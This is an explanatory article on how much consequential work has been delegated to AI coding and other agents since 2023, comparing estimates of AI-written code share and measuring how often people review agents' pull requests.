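# Delegation of consequential work to AI agents since 2023, and how much of it people check

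## What does it mean to delegate work to an AI agent?

Delegating work to an AI agent means letting an AI system carry out a task or make a decision, rather than asking it for a suggestion and then doing the work oneself, as was more usual before. Software companies, research groups, customer-service departments and public bodies have all delegated some of their work this way since 2023. People disagree about how much work is now delegated and how much of the result anyone checks. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "agent", "reviewed" and "written by AI" are each used to mean several quite different things.

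*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Its working definition is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a stricter definition in *A business leader's guide to working with agents*, which says an agent must plan, decide and act independently within limits that people set. Agents are easier to count under Anthropic's definition, because an observer can check whether a system has a tool that issues payments, while independence is a matter of degree.

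*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents work. A program called a harness sends the task to a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run the tests. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model's output marks the task as complete. The harness can ask the user for permission before a sensitive step, but users can turn these requests off with a setting called auto-approve.

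*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation involves assigning authority and responsibility, and therefore accountability for the outcome, as well as splitting a job into parts. Accountability is awkward with software. A shop can give an agent the authority to pay out money, but if a payment is wrong, a person still has to answer for it, possibly one who never saw the decision.

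Work is consequential when its errors cost money, harm someone or are hard to undo. Three of the properties Tomašev and colleagues use to sort tasks matter most for checking: how bad a failure would be, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much effort it takes to verify the result. A mathematical proof takes far less effort to verify than open-ended research. An email is harmless as a draft but nearly irreversible once a customer has it, so the stakes depend as much on what the agent does with the text as on its content.

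### The ladder of delegation

Suppose a customer writes to tell a shop that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a $60 refund. The shop could use AI in five ways, each handing over more of the work than the one before.

1. The AI suggests. An employee asks an AI system what the returns policy allows, then decides, writes the reply and pays the refund.
2. The AI drafts. The system reads the complaint, writes the reply and fills in the refund form. The employee edits both and sends them.
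3. The AI acts after approval. The agent has access to the payment system and prepares the refund, and the money moves when the employee clicks "approve".
4. The AI acts and reports. The agent pays the customer, and the refund appears on a list that a supervisor reads that evening.
5. The AI acts unattended. The agent pays, and the record goes into a log that nobody opens unless something else prompts them to.

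Drafting is the borderline case, since the AI does the writing but a person still takes the action. From the third step on, the agent takes it. The larger change is at the fourth step, where a person checks after the payment instead of before it.

Scales like this are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. The best-known recent one, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), ranks agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only watch the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. This scale puts the fourth and fifth steps of the refund ladder together in the observer class, although it matters a great deal for the customer and the shop's accounts whether anybody reads the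 log.

Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a narrow task. A refund bot at the fifth level of autonomy may therefore be much less capable than a research assistant at the second.

One agent can also be on several steps at once. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives a "refund agent" as an example, and BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports the accompanying advice to pass large refunds to a person. The cloud provider AWS explains in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that people rubber-stamp approvals when every action is sent to them, but that an agent has no bounds if no action is. This split seems sensible, though it is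 vendors' advice and not a measurement. It requires sorting actions correctly, and Feng and colleagues note that an agent may struggle to tell which ones are consequential. A fixed dollar threshold only partly helps, because a thousand mistaken refunds of $60 add up to $60,000 even though none of them looks large.

### From completion to unattended agents

Software development was the first field to move up the ladder. GitHub Copilot began in 2021 as a completion tool, which suggests the rest of a line or block as the programmer types. Cursor, a code editor designed around AI, started the same way in 2023. Chat soon joined completion, letting programmers ask about their code in ordinary language. On these first two steps of the ladder, the programmer still accepted or rejected each piece of code.

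Robbes and colleagues date the first coding assistant with agent-like abilities to 2024, but they found so little adoption that year that they began their count in January 2025. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI released its Codex agent in April, and Copilot gained an agent mode in May. A developer could now assign a bug report to an agent and get back a complete proposed change to the code.

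According to Anthropic, many of the most sophisticated agents of 2025 worked in a single conversation, while the leading systems of early 2026 combined several agents and ran for hours without human involvement. Companies adopted agents at different speeds. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software firm until April 2026, and the firm's in-house agents appeared only near the end of that period. Copilot and Cursor had each added an agent to a product that began with code completion, so a 2026 figure for "AI use" can mix several levels of delegation.

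### What "reviewed" means

Programmers who share a body of code usually work on a separate copy, or branch, and save their changes in batches called commits. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, explains in *About pull requests* that a pull request proposes merging the changes from one branch into another and gives colleagues a place to discuss them first. In a code review, colleagues examine the proposal and can comment, approve it, or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Administrators can require an approval before anyone merges. Without that requirement, a change can be merged with no review.

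GitHub's *Giving reviews* describes thorough reviewing as more than a read from top to bottom, with tools for working through a large change one file at a time. But approval takes one click, and a reviewer who spent an hour on the change can leave the same green tick as one who glanced at the title. To try to separate the two, He and colleagues distinguish silent approvals, which carry no written comment, from substantive reviews, which carry at least one. This proxy is reasonable but imperfect, because a careful reviewer who found nothing wrong may leave no comment, and a review that says only "looks good" counts as substantive.

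The reviewer may also be a bot. Bots accounted for about 38% of the review entries in that firm's records, so a raw count of reviews is a poor measure of human attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier findings that even the people involved in an agent's pull request are often steering the agent, which is closer to writing the code than to checking it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts only formal reviews by a human other than the author. This rule works well when the author is human, but if an agent opens the pull request under its own account, the developer who gave it the task could count as the outside reviewer.

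It helps to distinguish three quantities. Review coverage is the share of delegated work that a person looks at before it takes effect. Review depth is how closely the person looks, ideally measured as the chance of catching a serious error. Detection lag is how long the people responsible take to discover an agent's mistake or unauthorised act.

Researchers used the term "coverage" well before AI agents. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) gathers studies that relate it to software defects, including one by Bavota and Russo in which unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. But coverage alone can mislead badly. If reviewers look at a share *c* of the work (coverage) and catch a serious error with probability *d* when they look (depth), they stop roughly *c* × *d* of the serious errors, assuming the unreviewed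 work is no worse than the rest. With coverage of 80% and depth of 50%, they stop 40%. If they get tired and depth halves, they stop only 20%, although coverage is still 80%.

The depth of a review is hard to observe, because measuring it requires knowing which errors everyone missed. *Comprehension Audits* instead uses comments per thousand lines of code, which is a rough measure because a clean change needs few comments even when the reviewer is thorough.

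On the fourth and fifth steps of the ladder, no one reviews the agent's actions beforehand, so coverage is zero by definition and detection lag becomes the measure that matters. Suppose the refund agent misreads the returns policy and pays out $2,400 a day in error. A supervisor who reads the list every evening stops the loss at about $2,400. If no one notices until an audit ninety days later, the loss reaches $216,000. A short lag can make up for missing review when the shop can recover the money, but it helps much less with an email that has already been sent.

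A developer can check a coding agent's work by approving each step before it runs and by reviewing the finished code before merging it. Discussions often conflate these two checks. A developer can auto-approve every step and still read the finished pull request line by line, or approve each command by hand and then merge the result unread.

### Four kinds of evidence

Public traces are the easiest evidence to check. Many coding agents add a line to the commit message naming themselves as co-author, and others leave configuration files or characteristic branch names. Robbes and colleagues searched 129,134 GitHub projects for such marks. The search misses some AI use because completion tools leave no mark, Codex does not sign its commits, users can turn signatures off in Claude Code, and some developers prefer to check an agent's work and commit it under their own name. It can also overstate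 AI use or delegation. A project may contain a configuration file from an experiment that its developers dropped, and a signature does not show whether the developer supervised every line or none. Robbes and colleagues judge an undercount more likely overall, which seems right for AI use but is less clear for delegation.

Records of review are similarly incomplete. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out that a maintainer can inspect a pull request without commenting, so a lack of recorded review does not prove that nobody looked.

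Usage logs accurately record what people did with a particular tool or at a particular firm. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy draws on millions of interactions, but all of them are with one company's models, and the study cannot capture a review that a customer carries out later. A study by He and colleagues used logs and 196,212 pull requests from one firm. That firm paid for AI tools without usage limits and set a target of doubling output, and the researchers advise treating the effects they found as an upper bound, not an industry average. Logs can also depend on labels. The firm marked pull requests as "created-by-ai" under its own convention, and the researchers could not observe how the label was assigned.

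Surveys reach people whom no log covers, but their questions are vague. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 65% of the developers surveyed rely heavily on AI, but that figure includes 37% who reported "a moderate amount" of reliance, along with 20% who said "a lot" and 8% who said "a great deal". Someone who accepts completions all day and someone who hands whole features to an agent could both answer "a lot". People also misjudge their own work with these tools. Robbes and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers believed that AI had made them about 20% more productive, when it had made them 19% less productive. The developers used an early agent interactively, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the experiment is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

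Companies' statements about their own use of AI get the most attention and deserve the most suspicion, because no outsider audits them and each company picks its own definitions. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and then 75%, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google adds that its developers review this code, but an outsider cannot tell whether they read it or just click to approve it.

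### What "30% of code" can mean

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also cited "over 30%" as his figures for AI's share of code rose, and 9to5Google's *Google issues company-wide AI coding guidance to software engineers* repeats that number. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* gives one formula for code completion, which divides the characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed by hand. Leaving pasted code out of the denominator raises the share. Assuming that Pichai's percentages use the same formula would be a guess.

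Another company might count commits, which can give a very different share. Robbes and colleagues found that the median AI-assisted commit adds 34 lines, against 10 for a human one. If every commit had the median size for its kind, a project with AI in 30% of its commits would get 59% of its added lines from AI, and a project with 30% of its added lines from AI would have used AI in only 11% of its commits. Real commits vary widely in size, so the gap could be wider or narrower in any given project. A third company might average its developers' guesses.

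Even with a clear unit, the share of work produced by AI doesn't show the level of delegation. A programmer who gets 30% of their code's characters by accepting suggestions from a completion tool has at least seen each suggestion. If agents wrote the same 30% in pull requests that colleagues approved without comment, nobody may have read it.

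## How much new code do AI agents write?

Estimates from 2026 of the AI-written share of new code range from under 1% to over 80%. They could all be roughly right, because they measure different things in different places. The lowest are based on signatures that agents leave in established open-source projects, and the highest on AI companies' descriptions of their own work. Nobody has measured the share across the whole software industry.

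### What Google and Anthropic report

Google's reported share of AI-generated code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in April 2026. Pichai (2026) gave the latest figure in *Cloud Next '26*, a post for the company's cloud conference. He added that Google is "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", as Keegan of Sherwood News reports. If the shift was still under way, some of the 75% presumably came from completion and similar tools, so 75% is an upper limit on the share agents wrote.

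Outsiders have little evidence to test these claims against. According to The Decoder, Google's main example is a complex code migration that agents and developers finished six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls the timescales in Google's account "pretty impossible to fact-check" and adds that Meta was aiming for a similar share by the middle of the year. Meta's figure is a target rather than a measurement, and a target like this gives engineers a reason to label work as AI-written.

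The share of code written by AI can also rise without engineers writing less. If Google's engineers had written the same amount by hand throughout, AI would have produced about 33 lines for every 100 of theirs in October 2024 and 300 in April 2026. AI's share would have tripled, while the amount of AI-written code that somebody has to approve would have grown ninefold.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

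Anthropic's two figures are hard to reconcile. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all typed by hand, an eightfold increase would bring the total to 800 in 2026, and up to 160 of those would not be Claude's. Engineers could then be typing more code than they did in 2024, yet Anthropic quotes an employee who had written none for about five months. Claude's real share may be well above 80%, or the two figures may cover different groups or use different units. Anthropic is also a poor guide to other companies because it makes the agent, has an interest in showing that it works, and gives its staff models that customers do not yet have.

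### Traces on public code

For code outside these companies, researchers mostly count the traces that agents leave on GitHub. Robbes and colleagues search for traces of more than 50 agents. One useful trace is the guidance file, a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that gives an agent standing instructions about a project, such as how to run the tests. The harness loads this file automatically, so developers tend to save it alongside the code. The search also covers agents' accounts, co-author lines and branch names.

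In the first version of their study, Robbes and colleagues estimated that 15.85–22.60% of projects had adopted a coding agent by the end of October 2025. The range rose to 22.20–28.66% on 21 February 2026 and to 31.63–38.23% at the end of May, so the lower estimate roughly doubled in seven months. Younger projects adopted agents more often, but large, mature projects adopted them nearly as often as small ones. A project counts as an adopter whether an agent wrote most of its code or very little, so these figures do not measure the share of code that agents wrote.

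Counting commits gives much lower figures. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, examined about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026 in fifteen critical open-source projects. Fewer than 1% had an autonomous agent as their author or named an AI tool in a co-author line. Two projects supplied 73% of the AI-attributed commits, and almost half of the fifteen had none. RedMonk calls its result a floor because developers can commit an agent's code under their own names. RedMonk also favoured projects written in C, an older language common in basic infrastructure.

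A wider scan covered 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used software packages. It counted RedMonk's two kinds of mark and two more: a line crediting an AI tool with assistance, and the attribution formats of particular tools. The share of commits with a mark rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Almost all of the increase came from commits in which a human author credited an AI tool. Commits with an autonomous agent as the named author made up about 0.4% in both months, though their share rose in between. That figure can miss work done by autonomous agents, because Claude Code can write an entire change and still be listed only as co-author.

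*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows that Claude Code alone had signed over 5% of all public commits by early 2026. Agents seem to write a smaller share of new code in established projects than in the rest of GitHub.

Agents' share is higher still among pull requests. The research group Amplifying tracks agents' public output every day. Its *Coding Agents Index* (2026) counts some agents exactly, because they work through their own accounts, and estimates the output of others from public signals such as the credit they add to their work. It misses agents that act under the developer's own identity. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found an agent's mark on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests in its data for 1 December 2026, nearly all of them Claude Code's. Its October figure, for pull requests in 32 programming languages,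 was 30.1%, with 42.6% in Swift and 16.3% in Vue.

Amplifying's shares look more trustworthy than its weekly counts. Its index credits Claude Code with 514,000 pull requests in one week in August and 1.9 million in one week in late November, but Claude Code's share of all sampled pull requests was 18% in August and 16.9% in November. Both sets of figures can be right only if the total number of public pull requests nearly quadrupled in about three months. Amplifying warns that large estimated counts can swing by 30 to 40% between runs. The December edition also lists only nine pull requests from Google's agent Jules in its latest week, yet describes Jules as the surprise success of the year, so a detector has probably broken. All agents together accounted for 21% of the August sample, but that sample had only 600 pull requests and a margin of error of at least three points, so it is unclear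 whether the share has changed since.

Errors of this size can't explain the growth over a longer period. Amplifying counted 7,700 pull requests a week from Claude Code in September 2025 and 18,800 in December. But some of the growth in marks across all agents comes from new labelling. Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026, then began signing roughly a million commits a month, although its users had been producing code with it long before that.

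Detecting AI use from the code itself avoids the labelling problem. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise Python written with substantial AI help and applies it to over 30 million commits. This method can catch AI-written code that nobody declared, but it can also miss some and wrongly flag human code. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of human commits would report about 5% AI use in a project that had none. The study's method also cannot directly distinguish an agent's work from code that a developer copied out of a chatbot.

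### What developers estimate

Surveys can reach the private code that GitHub searches miss. DX, a company that studies developer productivity, collects data from more than 500 organisations each quarter. According to *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026), DX estimates AI's share of merged code by asking developers how much of theirs they believe AI wrote and averaging the answers. The average rose from 22% in the last quarter of 2025 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026. DX was still planning a measure drawn automatically from companies' code records.

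Averaging developers' percentages also gives a different result from measuring AI's share of all merged code. Suppose one developer merges 100 lines with no AI help and another merges 900 lines, 90% of them from AI. Their average is 45%, but AI wrote 81% of the code. If people who rely heavily on AI merge more code, DX's method understates the AI-written share, even when everyone answers accurately. It is unknown whether developers do answer accurately, and their errors could make the estimate too high or too low.

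The increase was largest among people who use AI every day, whose average went from 24.1% to 30.8%. Reock had expected a bigger change after more capable models came out in late 2025, and suspects most teams had not yet adapted how they work to these models.

### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates roughly from lowest to highest. The last column gives the likely error in treating each figure as the AI-written share of the code it covers.

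| Source | Date | Estimate | What it counts | Method | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | January–June 2026 | Under 1% | Commits in 15 critical projects | Agent as author or AI co-author line | Too low |
| Scan of heavily used packages | July 2026 | 5.32% (0.48% in August 2025) | Commits in 5,682 repositories | Four kinds of declared mark | Too low |
| Demirer and colleagues | Early 2026 | Over 5% | All public commits | Claude Code's signature only | Too low |
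| Amplifying | Late November 2026 | 17.8% | The 1,990 latest public pull requests | Agents' public marks | Probably too low |
| Amplifying | October 2026 | 30.1% | Public pull requests in 32 languages | Agents' public marks | Probably too low |
| Reock (DX) | January–March 2026 | 27.4% (22% a quarter earlier) | Merged code at over 500 organisations | Developers' own estimates | Unknown |
| Robbes and colleagues | End of May 2026 | 31.63–38.23% (15.85–22.60% in October 2025) | Projects with traces of an agent | Files, commit marks and agent accounts | Probably too high as a share of code |
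| Google, via The Decoder | April 2026 | 75% (25% in October 2024) | New code at Google | Company statement | Unaudited; too high for agents alone |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% (low single digits before February 2025) | Merged code at Anthropic | Company statement | Unaudited; far too high for the industry |

Most of the gap between "under 1%" and "about 4%" came from which projects each count included, and little of it from which marks each count accepted. The scan of heavily used packages repeated RedMonk's count, leaving out commits that only join two branches. It found RedMonk's two marks on 0.54% of commits in the fifteen projects and on 3.57% of commits in the larger set over the same six months. Accepting all four kinds of mark added only about half a percentage point in either sample.

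The estimates also differ because they use different units. In July 2026, the scan found marks of agents on 5.32% of commits but in 15.4% of the repositories active that month. Agents' commits also tend to be larger. Robbes and colleagues measured a median of 34 added lines for agents' commits and 10 for other commits. If commits in the scan were those sizes, the 5.32% would contain very roughly 16% of the added lines.

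Counts based on public marks of agent use all miss undeclared and private work. Demirer and colleagues compared their search of public projects with GitHub's internal records for its autonomous agent and found that the search had identified only 24.2% of the agent's users in November 2025. It is unclear how much code the other three quarters produced, though the users the search found did most of their agent work in public.

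Even so, the shares at Google and Anthropic remain higher than elsewhere, and they probably should be. A company that builds coding agents and gives them to every engineer will use them more than volunteers who maintain a twenty-year-old C library. For ordinary companies, the best figure is DX's 27.4%, which is based on opinion and dates from early 2026. On public GitHub, agents had left traces in between a sixth and a third of pull requests by late 2026, and the true share is probably higher.

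### Does more code mean more software?

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see whether extra code led to extra software. They compared three generations of tool: autocomplete, interactive agents that edit files and run tests while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone and then propose a change. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier, and tracked both for 30 weeks afterwards. They drew the comparison group from the previous year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI without leaving a trace.

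The table below gives the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is the sum of the other three.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228.2 | 741.3 | 658.3 | 1,627.8 |
| Files changed | 50.8 | 187.0 | 52.4 | 290.2 |
| Commits | 35.9 | 109.1 | 33.6 | 178.6 |
| Pull requests | 11.0 | 65.5 | 71.8 | 148.3 |
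| Projects worked on | 13.6 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 52.9 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | Not reported | 30.5 |

The study's headline figures are these totals, rounded to 180% more commits and 30% more releases (numbered versions of the software, packaged for people to use). The 180% combines the effects of all three generations, and autonomous agents contribute only about 34 percentage points of it. They contribute nothing to the releases figure because they cannot publish releases themselves.

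The 180% figure also overstates the growth in total work, because it averages each developer's own percentage change. Someone who went from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who went from 100 to 200. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Autonomous agents raised them by 105% and 7%, respectively. No single group experienced the whole 180% increase, because the autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

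Adopters might simply have been entering a busy period, so the researchers ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed a burst of activity that didn't last. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at about 23% more commits. Docker may itself make people more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as an upper bound on the bias, far below the 109% increase for interactive agents.

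The release figure is less certain. Most developers had published no releases in the weeks before adoption, and the study had to exclude them from that row, so the table's commit and release figures cover different groups of people. The results also vary by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code's users, but the effects for Codex and for GitHub's interactive agent were indistinguishable from zero. A count of releases also doesn't measure their contents, so a monthly release with three times as many new features still counts as one.

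Even so, the gain shrinks at nearly every stage between writing code and shipping it, and the researchers' explanation is that people still do much of the work in between. Someone has to fit the pieces together, review them, and decide that the result is ready. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor *A* while the human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by

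[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage depends on the output it receives, and *σ* measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. Fitting the autocomplete results gives *θ* ≈ 0.75 and *σ* ≈ 0.25, so *ρ* = −3. The low *σ* means extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of the people who have to deal with it.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that value, the formula predicts 54% more files, and the measured increase was 51%. Applied four more times, once for each remaining stage, the formula predicts 9% more releases, and the measured increase was 10%. With the same values, even an unlimited supply of code would increase files by at most 59% and releases by about 9%, so autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gains possible from writing code faster.

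Agents have exceeded this limit. Interactive agents increased the number of files changed by 187%, more than the model allows if they only write lines faster, so they must also be doing some of the later work. Autonomous agents open pull requests directly, and they have a larger effect on pull requests than on commits. The bottleneck seems to be moving towards the end of the process. The model is simplified, with two numbers fitted to five results, and the study infers the human bottleneck from the pattern without timing anyone's reviews. The model also assumes that an agent's output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it, so the limit doesn't apply to a team that merges agents' code unread.

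Some of the additional software reaches the public. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play partly recovered after a long decline, but there was no increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

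People are not using the new apps much. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were flat or falling in all three stores where they could measure use. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The additional apps may be poor, or users may have trouble finding them among so many others, and the data are consistent with either explanation. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, so it doesn't measure how much of the extra code at a company like Google or Anthropic is useful.

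## How much AI-written code does a person review?

Published figures for the share of agents' pull requests that a person reviews range from 16% to about 88%. The 16% comes from popular open-source projects in 2025 and leaves out silent approvals. The 88% comes from a wider set of open-source projects in February 2026. It covers only merged changes, and it counts a change as reviewed even if the only person in the discussion was the developer who gave the agent the task. The same studies also found different trends. Human review became rarer at one software firm as AI took over most of its coding, while on GitHub, review of agents' work rose from little to about as much as people's work gets.

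### A firm that set out to double its output

The most detailed record comes from the firm that He and colleagues studied, which sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling monthly merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests carried the firm's AI label.

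Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already far more prolific than their colleagues. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore overstate the tools' effect on output. To avoid this, He et al. used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They measured how much a developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The design is called "staggered" because developers started in different months.

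Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose habits did not change go from 20 to 22. Her output grew by 30% and theirs by 10%, so the design credits AI with about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10). The researchers' preferred version does this for all developers at once with a regression:

log(pull requests) = developer effect + month effect + *β* × AI use + error

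The developer effect accounts for a person's constant traits, such as seniority or a habit of making small changes. The month effect accounts for anything that changed everyone's output that month, including holidays and the target. AI use is 1 in months when the logs record the developer using Cursor or Claude Code, and 0 otherwise. The estimate of *β* is 0.201, which corresponds to about 22% more pull requests, since *e*^0.201 is about 1.22.

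This is the effect of AI only if adopters' output would otherwise have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they adopted, which supports that assumption, but it would still fail if some of them decided to work harder in the same month they started using Claude Code. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, give gains of 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. A single average also doesn't show how the gain grew over time. When He and colleagues allowed the gain to increase with use, it started at about 12% and reached 46% at April 2026 levels of use.

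These findings all concern output. For review, the researchers had only one company-wide series and no comparison group, so they could see what happened after the target but not how much of it AI caused.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold between early 2025 and April 2026, because there were more developers and the average developer opened more. The number of people reviewing grew 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person other than the author reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

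The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because the total was also growing. If the starting percentages describe early 2025, people commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests and 11 got no review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025. People commented on about 65 of those 310, and about 99 got no review, about nine times as many as before.

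Coverage fell almost entirely because a smaller share of pull requests received reviews with comments. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and handled the extra pull requests by approving them without comment.

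Review became rarer for everyone's work at the firm, not just for AI-written code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, those with the AI label were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. This comparison is weaker towards the end of the period, when only about a tenth of pull requests lacked the label.

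Review also became slower for a time. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to completion, and the delay then shortened. For pull requests that got a human comment, this figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 earlier. The firm shortened the delay by sending fewer changes through careful review, and late in the period it began to let some through with AI review and automatic approval.

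### What the firm's quality measures can show

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality despite much less human review, but their measures would miss many kinds of damage.

The source describes the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because a team that stops reading pull requests can merge good and bad ones at the same rate.

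Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, are more informative. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if weaker review had let through a lot of obviously broken code. The number of reverts per developer at the firm still rose by an estimated 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. The researchers had no access to the firm's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether these fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code. As a partial test, they checked what authors did in the week after merging a pull request. After an AI-labelled one, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in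 the same repository, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Once the researchers accounted for this general rise in activity, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

That test misses a bug that another developer fixes, or one that surfaces three months later. The study also has no data on outages, security holes or how hard the code has become to maintain. The results make a sudden, visible collapse in quality unlikely, but they don't show that it was safe for the firm to drop reviews, because the errors a careful reviewer catches may be the ones nobody notices within two weeks.

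### How 61% can become 29%

On GitHub, the share of AI-written code with a recorded review depends heavily on which projects are counted. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. Of 33,596 pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), 61% had no recorded review. In the projects for which the researchers also had a sample of human work, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's.

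Both figures for agents are right, because the 61% mixes two groups of projects. Only 9,616 of the agents' pull requests came from projects with sampled human work. The other 23,980 came from elsewhere, and subtraction shows that about 74% of those had no review. The average is 61% because the second group is so much larger:

0.29 × 29% + 0.71 × 74% ≈ 61%

Statisticians call this a composition effect. Comparing the 61% with the human 35% would wrongly attribute a difference between projects to agents. The researchers do not explain why the second group of projects differs. Many may have a single owner who gives an agent a task and merges the result, with no colleague to ask for a review, but this is a guess.

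These figures also depend on the definition of review, which included comments by AI reviewers but not approvals without a comment. In the narrower set of projects, 41% of agents' pull requests had comments from AI reviewers only. People took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests, about the same as the 31% for pull requests written by people. Across all the popular projects, people took part in reviewing only 16% of agents' pull requests.

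In the narrower set, about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to the agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A reviewer might give such an instruction after reading the code closely, or after only seeing that a test had failed.

### Open-source AI projects

The choice of weights can make a gap disappear in the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only formal reviews by someone other than the author within eight weeks of the pull request's creation. They detected AI use from public marks, so their "non-AI" group includes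 some undeclared AI-written code.

In June 2026, people reviewed 71% of merged pull requests with detected AI use and 79% of the others. The median monthly gap was 8.1 percentage points. Averaging the review rates of individual repositories, with more weight given to those with more core contributors, gives 78% for both groups in June and no consistent gap over the whole period.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A project with 20 core contributors reviews 80% of pull requests, whether from humans or AI, and merges 800 from humans and 100 from AI. A project with two core contributors reviews 40% of each kind and merges 100 of each. Pooling all the pull requests gives a review rate of 76% for human work and 60% for AI work, although neither project treats them differently. Weighting each project's rate by its number of core contributors gives 76% for both. The real gap may likewise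 exist because AI-written code is concentrated in projects that review little of any code. The pooled rate is still the right measure of how much AI-written code is merged without review, but it is a poor guide to whether reviewers are more lenient with AI.

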